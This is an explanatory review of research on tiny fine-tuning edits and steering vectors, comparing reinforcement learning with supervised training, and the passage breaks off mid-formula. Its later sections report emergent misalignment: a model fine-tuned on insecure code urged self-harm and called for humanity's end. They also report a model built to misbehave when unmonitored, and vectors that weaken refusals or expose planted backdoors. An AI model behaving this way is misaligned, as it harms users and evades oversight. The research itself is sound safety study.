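Training a single parameter with reinforcement learning added about 4 points. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) worked best with at least a million trained parameters. With 13, SFT still gained 7 points, nearly half as much as reinforcement learning, but increasing the count to 120 added only one more point.

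Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT wastes capacity because it doesn't distinguish the parts of an answer that matter from the parts that don't. If a supplied solution calls a quantity "the total" rather than "the sum", SFT pushes the model towards that wording as strongly as towards the right number. In reinforcement learning, wording unrelated to the reward varies between sampled answers, so its effects tend to cancel out, while the effects of useful steps add up.

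The SFT runs also trained on answers that the model hadn't written, whereas reinforcement learning used the model's own. Morris and colleagues note that SFT might behave differently on the model's own outputs. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the reward or the source of the answers made the tiny edits work.

The results also show that the bit count is a loose upper bound. Three passes with four answers per problem make 90,000 answers, so the rewards could supply up to 90,000 bits. The 13-number edit takes up only 208 bits, so nearly all of those 90,000 bits were redundant or unnecessary for reaching 91%.

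### Two scores for the same untrained model

The 76% starting score is uncertain. In a second set of experiments in the same paper, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after a 13-number edit, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15.

Morris and colleagues took the 88.2% from another group's project, SimpleRL, and seem to have measured the 76% themselves. They don't explain the difference. The 3-billion-parameter model shows a similar gap. SimpleRL reports an untrained score of 76.0%, but in one of Morris and colleagues' own experiments the model reached about 70% after gaining over 10 points, which implies that it started below 60%. Untrained models therefore seem to score lower in the team's tests than in SimpleRL's, perhaps because of the prompt or the required answer format. If so, part of the 15-point gain from the tiny edits may have come from learning how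 to present an answer.

### Harder problems and other models

The second set of experiments used 8,523 of the hardest problems in the SimpleRL training data. The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics tests, including GSM8K and two sets of competition problems, AIME and AMC.

| Model | Untrained | 13 or 16 numbers | One number per matrix (196 or 252) | About 100,000 numbers | Full fine-tuning |
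|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 | 45.0 | 46.9 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | not tested | 43.7 | 55.0 | 59.5 |

Training one number per matrix gave the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning. The same number of trained parameters gave the version specialised for mathematics, which has the same size and shape, only 29%. The number of trained parameters that is enough for one model can therefore be far too small for a closely related one.

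Small differences in the table mean little, because AIME has only 30 problems and one extra right answer adds over half a point to the six-test average. The full fine-tuning figures come from SimpleRL and may be for a different starting model, since Sinii and colleagues list the same three SimpleRL scores (78.2, 38.6 and 40.4) under the plain Qwen2.5-7B, not the Instruct version.

Training about a dozen parameters gave the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model 66% of the full gain, compared with 29% for the 3-billion-parameter Instruct model. Morris and colleagues expect trillion-parameter models to need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks, but this extrapolates far beyond the models they tested.

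Llama needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen to reach the same accuracy. Llama reached 85% on GSM8K with 500 trained parameters and barely improved with fewer than five. With 100 trained parameters, the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 60%, while Qwen at the same size averaged 74%.

### What each kind of training stores

The claim that reinforcement learning stores less than SFT at first rested only on a counting argument. In July 2026, Tan and colleagues measured how much each method stores. They trained the same rank-4 LoRA, with 2.2 million parameters, on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct by SFT and by GRPO, using three passes over 2,000 problems each time.

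The first task was adding three-digit numbers. The untrained model was right 77% of the time, and both methods raised this to about 94%. The researchers estimated how much each edit had stored about its training examples by calculating how many bits it saved in encoding the 2,000 training answers, then subtracting the saving on 2,000 new ones. Skill at addition reduces the bits needed for both sets, so the remainder should come from memory of particular examples.

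One set might also be slightly easier than the other. Control edits trained on different additions correct for this. The difference was 215 bits for the SFT edits and 22 for their controls, which leaves 193. It was 113 bits for the GRPO edits and 55 for their controls, which leaves about 57. SFT had therefore stored roughly three times as many bits as GRPO at equal accuracy. The ratio is imprecise because there were only three seeds and the SFT controls varied by 36 bits. SFT also used a learning rate ten times as high.

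Both amounts are tiny. Even 193 bits is only a tenth of a bit per training example, and an edit of this size could store millions of bits. GRPO stored some information because the model already got most sums right. It repeatedly sampled the same correct answers, each containing the whole sum, and was rewarded for them.

The difference was much larger for facts the model couldn't guess. In a second task, the model had to read a detail from a made-up staff record, and both methods reached 100%. The researchers also planted training questions about secrets that no record contained, such as a particular user's two-digit code. The model stored 92% of the information in the two-digit secrets and 60% of the information in a set of eight-digit ones when trained with SFT, but none when trained with GRPO.

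GRPO can only reward answers that the model samples. For each two-digit secret that appeared 64 times in the training set, the model wrote 1,536 answers, and at most ten were right. It never produced any of the eight-digit secrets. More parameters wouldn't have helped, because the rewards contained almost no information for the edit to store.

### One vector in every layer

Steering vectors are another way to make an edit small. Sinii and colleagues trained them on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems, and compared the result with full fine-tuning on the same data. On Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors amount to 0.0016% of the model's parameters. The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics tests.

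| Model | Untrained | One vector per layer | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |

The vectors scored within a point of full fine-tuning on every model except the plain Llama-3.1-8B, where they achieved about 70% of full fine-tuning's gain. This comparison is cleaner than the one in the TinyLoRA paper because the same group trained both edits from the same starting models.

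The gains over the untrained models are harder to interpret. On MATH-500, a standard test of 500 maths problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 0.9% before training and 57.5% afterwards. The model probably didn't learn that much mathematics from the vectors. Training rewarded only correct answers inside a marked box, so much of the improvement may come from learning to finish a solution and put the answer in the right place.

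### Evidence for a minimum size

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, report results less favourable to very small edits. They tested more than 12 edit methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to write out long reasoning. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the model scored 40.5 before further training, 44.9 after full fine-tuning and 42.5 after rank-32 LoRA. VeRA, which freezes two random LoRA matrices and trains only vectors that rescale them, scored 40.7. Training only the model's normalisation steps gave 41.8, and IA³, which multiplies some activations by trained vectors, gave 22.3. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't need many trained parameters but does need a certain minimum, and that rank-1 LoRA falls below it, contrary to what Thinking Machines found.

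Some of these failures can't be due to a lack of parameters. IA³ starts with no change to the model, so even the smallest version could have kept the original model's score of 40.5. Its score fell by 18 points because training damaged the model. PiSSA, a form of LoRA that starts from the frozen matrix's strongest directions, scored 0.2 with the same number of trainable parameters as ordinary LoRA.

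The learning rate is probably part of the problem. Yin and colleagues varied it in separate checks, but they used the same rate, 0.00001, for every method in this comparison. If the best rate for LoRA is ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, a shared rate puts one of them at a disadvantage. VeRA may have needed an even higher rate.

The starting model may also explain part of the disagreement. It had already learned to write long solutions, so an edit could gain little by teaching it that, and even full fine-tuning added only 4.4 points. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA edits on the same model and got results comparable to several fully fine-tuned versions. Their best edit raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 7 problems out of 30 to 13, and cost $9 to train and test. That score came from the best of several checkpoints, so luck may have contributed, and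 the edit was an ordinary LoRA, not a tiny one.

The two groups also report different scores for the untrained model on MATH-500, 72.0% in one study and 82.6% in the other. This gap is more than twice the average gain that Yin and colleagues measured from full fine-tuning, so scores from different papers are a poor guide to the minimum number of trained parameters.

### Had Qwen already seen the tests?

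Many of the most striking results come from Qwen2.5 models, whose pretraining data may have included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems exactly on LiveMathBench, a test released after Qwen2.5.

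Qwen also improved on MATH-500 when it was trained with random rewards, while Llama didn't. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in any training data. Qwen improved reliably on these only when the rewards were correct. They conclude that random rewards had helped Qwen recall problems it had memorised.

If the solutions are already in the frozen weights, an edit only has to make them easier to retrieve, which might take very few numbers. Of the six tests in TinyLoRA's average, Qwen2.5-7B could complete problems from MATH-500, AMC and the 2024 AIME, but hardly any from Minerva. Edits of 13 to 63 numbers raised the Minerva score by less than 2 points in both Instruct models, but the score rose by 8 to 11 points once every matrix had its own number.

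This pattern fits the contamination explanation but doesn't establish it. Minerva covers other sciences as well as mathematics, so it may need a larger change. The smallest edit to the 3-billion-parameter model also raised its AIME score by less than a point, even though AIME shows signs of leakage. The audit didn't include GSM8K, the benchmark used for the 91% result.

Contamination is a weaker objection to the rank-1 LoRA result, because Thinking Machines obtained it using Llama. The vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained also matched full fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But all these experiments were on mathematics, and Morris and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to fields such as science or creative writing.

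### Abilities the model already had

Contamination is an extreme case of a more general explanation, that small edits work by bringing out abilities the frozen model already has. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLVR as making occasionally successful behaviours dependable. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge for GSM8K and needs only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. In their experiments, larger edits tended to produce longer answers and higher rewards. *Tina* similarly proposes that LoRA quickly teaches the format of good reasoning and leaves the model's knowledge mostly unchanged.

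Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the fixed layout around each question, greatly lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score before reinforcement learning. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model back to what it could do without the template.

Reinforcement learning can sometimes do more than recover such losses. On the newly generated arithmetic problems, training with correct rewards raised the model's performance above Wu and colleagues' estimate of the best it could do before training. They didn't vary the size of the edit, so their result doesn't show whether training only 13 numbers, or one vector per layer, could have done the same.

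### The same pattern in image generators

Image generators provide a test outside mathematics. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps. Reinforcement learning can teach these models to draw legible text or to place several objects correctly. The right picture depends on the prompt, so we might expect the edit to need to affect the model differently for each prompt.

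The researchers took models that others had trained by reinforcement learning and tried to reproduce their behaviour by applying fixed vectors, the same for every prompt, to the frozen original models. For the image generator SD3.5-M, the vectors contained 288,768 numbers, compared with 18.8 million in a LoRA trained by reinforcement learning. The vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the improvement in reward across six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% on two video models.

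The simplest way to choose the vectors, averaging the difference between the two models' activations, recovered only 21.5% of the gain in drawing text. Training the vectors to match the other model's output at each step recovered 94.4% with the same number of parameters.

Vectors trained directly by reinforcement learning, without copying a fully trained model, reached 104.6% of the earlier gain for text and 103.6% for a score that predicts human preferences. When 25 people compared the pictures, those made with these vectors did about as well as those from the original reinforcement learning.

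The frozen model makes the edit's effect depend on the prompt. In SD3.5-M, the parts of the model that generate the image get information about the prompt through attention. When Meral and colleagues replaced that information with the values from the unedited model, only 20.5% of the edit's gain in drawing text remained. The LoRA also relied on this route, keeping only 26.4% of its gain after the replacement.

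The vectors did less well when the model had to learn something new. Meral and colleagues tried to reproduce SFT edits that had taught SD3.5-M to draw six fictional people. The vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the improvement in likeness, and a LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered more. For the edits trained by reinforcement learning, a LoRA of that size had no clear advantage over the vectors on any of the image models they compared.

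## Do small edits work on inputs unlike those they were trained on?

Some small edits work well on new kinds of input, but not because they are small. A vector trained on one example can change a model's behaviour on hundreds of others. But vectors with the same number of parameters range from almost useless to better than a LoRA, depending on how researchers compute them and where they add them.

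The counting argument for small edits fails when there is only one training example. A steering vector for Llama-3.1-8B takes up 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. Specifying one token from the model's vocabulary takes at most 17 bits, so a 100-token answer takes at most 1,700. In principle, the vector could store the whole answer 38 times. If the vector still works on new inputs, the reason must be the frozen model or the way training searches for the vector.

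### Vectors trained on one prompt

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for hidden behaviours without choosing one in advance. They add a vector v at an early layer and train it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In simplified form, training maximises

‖z(v) − z(0)‖, with ‖v‖ = R,

where z(v) is the later layer's activations with the vector added and R is a fixed length. If R is too small, nothing interesting happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, so the researchers train many and read what the model writes with each.

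Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on a single prompt for Qwen-1.8B, a small base model. The prompt gave one arithmetic problem with its answer but no working (if a = 6 + 2 and b = 3 + 7, then a × b is 80), then asked for a × b where a = 5 + 6 and b = 2 + 7. This format encouraged the model to guess, and without a vector it got only 11% of similar problems right. Seven of the vectors made the model work step by step, and one of those seven raised accuracy on problems with other numbers to 63%.

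Training used no correct answers, so the vector can't have stored any. Qwen could already do the multiplication in steps, and the vector made it do so. On the training prompt, the model still guessed 80 at first, but then explained its working and reached the right answer, 99.

The scoring may slightly exaggerate the gain. A response counts as correct if it contains the right product anywhere in one of three set phrases, so a longer response has more chances to include one. Mack and Turner also chose which of 32 vectors to report, but that choice takes only 5 bits, so luck is unlikely to explain a rise of 52 points unless there were very few test problems.

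Changing only the numbers in a problem is a mild test. A harder test used 32 vectors, all trained on the same harmful request, which Qwen-14B-Chat normally refuses. Most of them only changed the wording of the refusal. Two weakened the model's refusals, both of this request and of others. Another two made the model treat the request as a question about a fantasy game, and they affected unrelated questions in the same way. With one of these vectors, the model answered a question about mining diamonds with instructions for Minecraft.

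The same vector also disrupted some of the model's knowledge. When asked how to tame a wolf, the edited model recommended fish, which doesn't work in Minecraft. The original model correctly recommended bones if the question mentioned the game.

These vectors are unusual. Mack and Turner's impression was that random vectors of the same length usually only change the wording of the model's normal output. Their method also missed some behaviours. They fine-tuned Qwen-1.8B to solve arithmetic problems normally, but to say that it loves cheese when the first two numbers were both 0. Of 100 vectors trained on one ordinary problem, two brought out this behaviour in the base model and one in the chat model. No vector revealed a subtler backdoor, in which the model multiplied instead of adding when the first two numbers were 4 and 2.

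Mack and Turner also used their method to train larger edits, each a LoRA on the output matrix of one MLP. One of these made Qwen-1.8B answer the arithmetic problems in Portuguese. The model still answered in Portuguese when given new numbers, but it made a different mistake each time. For (1 + 2) × (5 + 3), it gave −24 instead of 24, and for (3 + 3) × (9 + 1), it gave 12 instead of 60.

Their preliminary impression was that LoRA edits generalised less coherently than vectors, which didn't surprise them because LoRA can produce a wider range of changes. This is only weak evidence for smaller edits, because they gave no accuracy figure for the LoRA, and its training prompt had a different layout and no worked example. The objective may also put larger edits at a disadvantage. It favours any big change in activations, and a more flexible edit has more ways to make big changes that don't correspond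 to a useful behaviour.

### Training towards a chosen behaviour

In 2025, Dunefsky and Cohan trained vectors on one example to produce a chosen behaviour. They raised the probability of a particular answer to one prompt, lowered it, or raised the probability of one answer while lowering that of another.

Dunefsky and Cohan got their clearest result with a model that other researchers had trained to misbehave when unobserved. In role-play scenarios, the model chose the harmful of two options only if the prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. The pair trained each vector on a single prompt where the model behaved well. The table shows how often their best vector reversed the model's choice on test prompts.

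| Edit | Prompts where the model normally chose the harmless option | Prompts where it normally chose the harmful option |
|---|---|---|
| Add the vector | 93.4% reversed | 15.9% reversed |
| Subtract the vector | 1.1% reversed | 83.4% reversed |

Adding the vector usually led to the harmful choice, and subtracting it usually led to the harmless one. Training included no unmonitored prompts, so the second column shows out-of-distribution generalisation. The test's creators had earlier tried a vector computed from averaged activations, also without unmonitored prompts. Both adding and subtracting that vector made the model choose harmful options.

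Results depended on which prompt the researchers used to train each vector, so the best vector was not typical. The model also chose between only two answers, which is an easier test than writing free text.

Results varied more in a second case, where the aim was to reduce a chat model's refusals. All 24 vectors tested had the same number of parameters. The best worked on nearly every test request, but only three worked on more than 70% of requests. A vector for another model also did well, but that result relied on more than one example because the researchers had adjusted the vector's settings using a handful of extra prompts.

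In a third case, the vectors generalised but didn't fully produce the intended change. If someone starts Gemma-2-2B's answer with the claim that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician, the model tends to continue with "Just kidding!" and a correction. The vectors removed phrases like "Just kidding!" from every answer, but the model still switched to the true facts. An averaged vector had the same effect, so training on only one example can't fully explain why the change was incomplete.

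### When averaged vectors fail

The usual way to compute an averaged vector is

s = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)],

where a is the activation at a chosen layer, xᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ is an answer that shows the behaviour and yᵢ⁻ is one that doesn't. This vector has as many numbers as a trained one. But nothing in the calculation checks whether adding it to the model produces the behaviour, whereas gradient descent adjusts a trained vector according to its effect on the model.

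*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect of steering vectors varies greatly between inputs and between behaviours. Some of the variation comes from irrelevant biases. For instance, if most answers that show a behaviour begin with "Yes", the vector might partly push the model towards saying "Yes". The vectors often still worked after reasonable changes to the prompt, but failed for several concepts. They transferred somewhat better when the model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts.

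Braun looked for the cause of such failures in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. For each set, he computed a vector from 250 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 other questions from the same set. On average, the vectors made the desired answer more likely. But even though the test questions were of the same kind as the training data, the vectors made the desired answer less likely on about a third of them. This share ranged from 3% for some behaviours to 50% for others.

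A vector was more reliable when the differences being averaged pointed in similar directions. For example, the average of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) is (1, 0), which points in nearly the same direction as both. But the average of (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) is (0.1, 0), which is almost at right angles to both and so represents neither well.

Vectors also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed separate groups. To measure this, Braun projected all the activations onto the vector and calculated

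d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √[(σ₊² + σ₋²)/2],

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the two groups and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances. Behaviours with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer questions where the vector backfired.

More data would probably not have fixed the unreliable vectors. For most behaviours, a vector from 150 pairs already pointed in almost the same direction as one from 500. Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors sometimes pointed in very different directions, but they worked about equally well overall and tended to work poorly on the same behaviours.

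He concludes that a constant shift is too simple to represent some behaviours. This is plausible, but he tested only averaged vectors at one layer of one model. Two standard classifiers found directions that fully separated the answers even for a hard-to-steer behaviour. This doesn't show that a better steering vector exists, because he measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the classifiers, and a classifier with 4,096 adjustable numbers can split that many activations into almost any two groups.

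### Prompts, vectors and larger edits on the same concepts

*AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark for making a model bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. The training data for each concept include 72 ordinary instructions, each with an answer that mentions the concept. The test uses other instructions. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept (c), its relevance to the instruction (i) and its fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

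3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 therefore give 1.5, while a fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept scores nothing.

The table gives scores for Gemma-2-9B. Sun and colleagues list the LoRA and ReFT-r1 scores, and the others appear in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*.

| Method | Form of the edit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | None | 1.075 |
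| ReFT, rank 4 | Input-dependent change along four directions | 0.777 |
| ReFT-r1 | One trained direction | 0.630 |
| LoRA | Low-rank change to weights | 0.602 |
| Averaged vector | One vector | 0.322 |
| Vector trained at a fixed strength | One vector | 0.024 |

In *AxBench*, a written prompt, which has no trained parameters, beat every edit. *AxBench* concludes that steering performs far worse than prompting and fine-tuning, although ReFT-r1 closes some of the gap. It tests full fine-tuning only on the smaller Gemma-2-2B and for only 20 concepts, so it doesn't show how full fine-tuning would compare with the other methods here.

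Edit size doesn't predict score in this table. ReFT-r1 uses one direction and scores slightly higher than LoRA. The two plain vectors have the same number of entries as that direction but score much lower. Training a vector with gradient descent doesn't guarantee a good score, since a trained vector has the lowest score.

That vector failed because its strength, the α in h + αv, was always 1 during training. When researchers varied the strength during training and then chose the best value for each vector, the score rose from 0.024 to 0.788. The number of entries and the type of loss stayed the same.

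### Better vectors of the same size

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) further improves the training with a preference-based method called RePS. It trains the vector to favour an answer that mentions the concept over one that doesn't, whereas ordinary training only raises the probability of the answer that does. RePS beat ordinary training on four sizes of Gemma model and significantly reduced the gap with prompting.

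Bao and colleagues, in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained the vector's strength together with the vector. This added one parameter, but they no longer had to generate hundreds of answers for each vector to find the best strength. For a model of width n, they started the strength at a value proportional to √n and the vector's entries at a size proportional to 1/√n. They scaled the learning rates in the same way so that neither the strength nor the vector dominated the training.

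They also add the vector to only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and attention carries its effect to later tokens. The usual method adds it to every token, including those the model writes. The table gives AxBench scores for the various ways of training one vector.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt, for comparison | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
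| Ordinary training, varied strength | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Ordinary training, trained strength | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| The same, on a few prompt tokens | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| Preference training (RePS) | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Preference training, trained strength, a few prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

The best vectors slightly beat a written prompt on the smallest and largest models, but not on Gemma-2-9B. The same OpenAI model wrote the training answers and scored the results, as in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

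In a smaller test with ten concepts, the score clearly depended on which tokens the vector was added to. On Qwen2.5-32B, adding it to the first two tokens of the prompt scored 0.91, adding it to the last two scored 1.11, and adding it to all four scored 1.16. Adding it to every token scored 0.93.

Better extraction can also improve vectors that researchers compute from activations rather than train on the model's answers. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested 512 concepts in five groups: fears, moods, personas, experts and people who love a particular place. For example, they found the vector for a fear of marriage by comparing prompts that told the model to play someone with this fear with prompts that didn't.

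The result depends heavily on which token supplies the activations. Every prompt for Llama-3.1-8B ended in the same four tokens, which mark the start of the model's reply. Activations from one of these tokens gave vectors that worked for 75% of the fears, while those from another worked for 9%. The best token for fears was the worst for moods, so Davarmanesh and colleagues chose the token separately at each layer, taking the one with the highest attention to the instruction that introduced the concept. This raised the overall success rate from 49% to 78%.

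They then allowed for differences between prompts. An instruction to play someone who is afraid of snakes should affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than the answer to "What color is the sky?" Earlier methods labelled both prompts as expressing the concept equally. The new method labels each prompt by how strongly the chosen token attends to the instruction, then finds the direction that best predicts these labels. With this change, the method worked for about 95% of the concepts.

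This figure isn't comparable with AxBench scores because the concepts and the scoring differ. The edit is also larger, with one vector for nearly every layer, or 126,976 numbers for 31 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. But the earlier method also steered nearly every layer and succeeded with fewer than half of the concepts, so the extra numbers don't explain the improvement. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, steering about half the layers worked about as well as steering 70 of them.

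### From short instructions to long problems

AxBench mostly tests instructions like those in the training data. Bao and colleagues made the test harder by applying the same vectors to GSM8K maths problems, with prompts of around 1,000 tokens, compared with averages of 13 to 21 tokens in the smaller test of placement. The table shows how well the model included the concept, on the AxBench scale, and how often it solved the problem. The vectors come from ordinary training with a trained strength.

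| Method | Measure | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | Problems solved | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Written prompt | Steering score | 1.03 | 1.33 | 1.47 |
| Written prompt | Problems solved | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| Vector on every token | Steering score | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Vector on every token | Problems solved | 10.7% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | Steering score | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1.04 |
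| Vector on four prompt tokens | Problems solved | 50.5% | 68.4% | 78.2% |

When the prompts became longer, the steering score of the vector applied to four prompt tokens fell by about half on the Gemma models but hardly changed on Qwen. The same form of edit can therefore transfer well in one model and poorly in another. On the Gemma models, the vector applied to every token lost less of its score, perhaps because it continues to act while the model generates text.

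Adding a vector to every token also cut Qwen's accuracy on the problems from 97% to under 7%, although the edit changed none of the model's weights. Adding the vector to only four tokens avoided most of this loss but still lowered accuracy by about 19 points. The written prompt also reduced accuracy, so some of the loss probably comes from having to mention an unrelated concept while doing arithmetic.

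Vectors did better than written prompts when the user told the model to leave the concept out. A written prompt to include the concept was the easiest method to override, while vectors applied to every token, with preference training and at full strength, were the hardest. This resistance may be useful to a developer, but it also makes the model less responsive to the user.

### Comparing edits of different sizes

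At the same layer of Gemma-2-9B, single vectors scored from 0.024 to 0.905 on AxBench, while the gap between LoRA and rank-4 ReFT was only 0.175. On this task, how researchers train and apply an edit matters more than the difference in size between a vector and these larger edits.

None of these experiments changes size alone, so they don't show that size has no effect. Preference training uses extra answers that leave the concept out, so vectors trained this way learn from more data than ordinary ones. Edits also differ in which layers they change, which tokens they act on and whether someone adjusts their strength after training. The best vector beats LoRA, but researchers have spent more than a year improving the vector method, while the LoRA score is a baseline from the original benchmark. Preference training might improve LoRA too.

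A fairer test would train edits of several ranks at the same layer, with the same examples and objective, and tune each one equally carefully. It would then evaluate them on longer prompts, different wording and unrelated tasks. Mack and Turner came closest when they compared vectors and LoRA using the same objective, but they didn't measure the LoRA's accuracy.

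## Why do some small edits change far more than was intended?

A small edit can spread bad behaviour far beyond its training data if the frozen model already has an internal direction that affects its answers to every kind of question. The edit may fit the training examples more easily by moving along that direction than by learning when to behave badly. A larger edit sometimes learns only the narrow behaviour, but bad behaviour can also spread widely under full fine-tuning. The directions an edit can use may matter more than its number of parameters.

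### Bad answers that spread

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the edited model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the end of humanity.

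Betley and colleagues also trained models on flawed code that was presented as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the broad misbehaviour then largely disappeared, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the answers matters. But this control did not work in Nadaf's own runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

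Researchers get these percentages by asking another language model to rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how harmless and well-meaning it is) and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on which questions are asked. Nadaf reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% on a set of 48. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 13 training sets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in quite different ways.

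Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on wrong answers in eight other fields, from health to car maintenance. Subtle mistakes had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. Bad behaviour also spread when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. Rewards contain little information, so the researchers suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

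They looked for this representation with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Of 2.1 million directions, one they call the "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Adding it to GPT-4o's activations made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better.

### How small can the edit be?

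Two papers from 2025, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* and *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, looked for emergent misalignment in small models and after small edits. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, cite them as showing that a rank-1 LoRA on only a few layers is enough to cause it, and that even a model with 0.5 billion parameters can become misaligned.

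Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also produced the effect by training a single rank-1 LoRA on risky financial advice, using the same Qwen model as Nadaf. This model has a width of 5,120, so a rank-1 edit to a square matrix of that width contains 10,240 numbers. A rank-32 LoRA on all the layer matrices produced the effect too.

Rao and colleagues then trained the model on good financial advice, and it seemed to recover after only 40 examples. It stayed aligned when they trained it on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the recovered model misaligned again. So some of the apparent change in alignment depended on the form of the answers. They also found no consistent link between the model's behaviour and sudden turns in the direction of the rank-1 edit during training,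 which earlier work had treated as a sign of misalignment.

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) report in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that steering vectors, too, can spread bad behaviour, although they note that earlier studies disagree.

### Why the general solution may be easier

Suppose every training example is a bad answer to a medical question. The model could fit these examples by answering only medical questions badly (the narrow solution) or by answering all questions badly (the general solution), because the examples include no other questions.

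Soligo and colleagues argue that the general solution is easier to learn, both in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025) and in a 2026 paper. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary of the 2026 paper, the general solution needs a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. Size here means the norm of the change (its length as a vector), not the number of trainable parameters.

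A toy calculation shows how the general solution could need a smaller change. Suppose an edit makes an answer worse by the amount

2a + bm,

where a and b are trainable and m is 1 for a medical question and 0 for any other. The number a acts through a feature that all questions share, which is twice as strong as the medical feature. To fit the training data, the edit must make medical answers worse by 1, so 2a + b = 1.

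The narrow solution is a = 0 and b = 1, which has length 1. The shortest solution is a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, with length √(0.4² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.45. It makes answers to other questions worse by 0.8, so it is mostly general. Training that starts from no change and moves in small steps tends to find short solutions like this one. Both solutions have two trainable parameters, so the parameter count doesn't distinguish them.

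One way to push training towards a narrow solution is to add a KL penalty, as some RLVR methods do. Kaczér and colleagues minimised

SFT loss + λ·KL,

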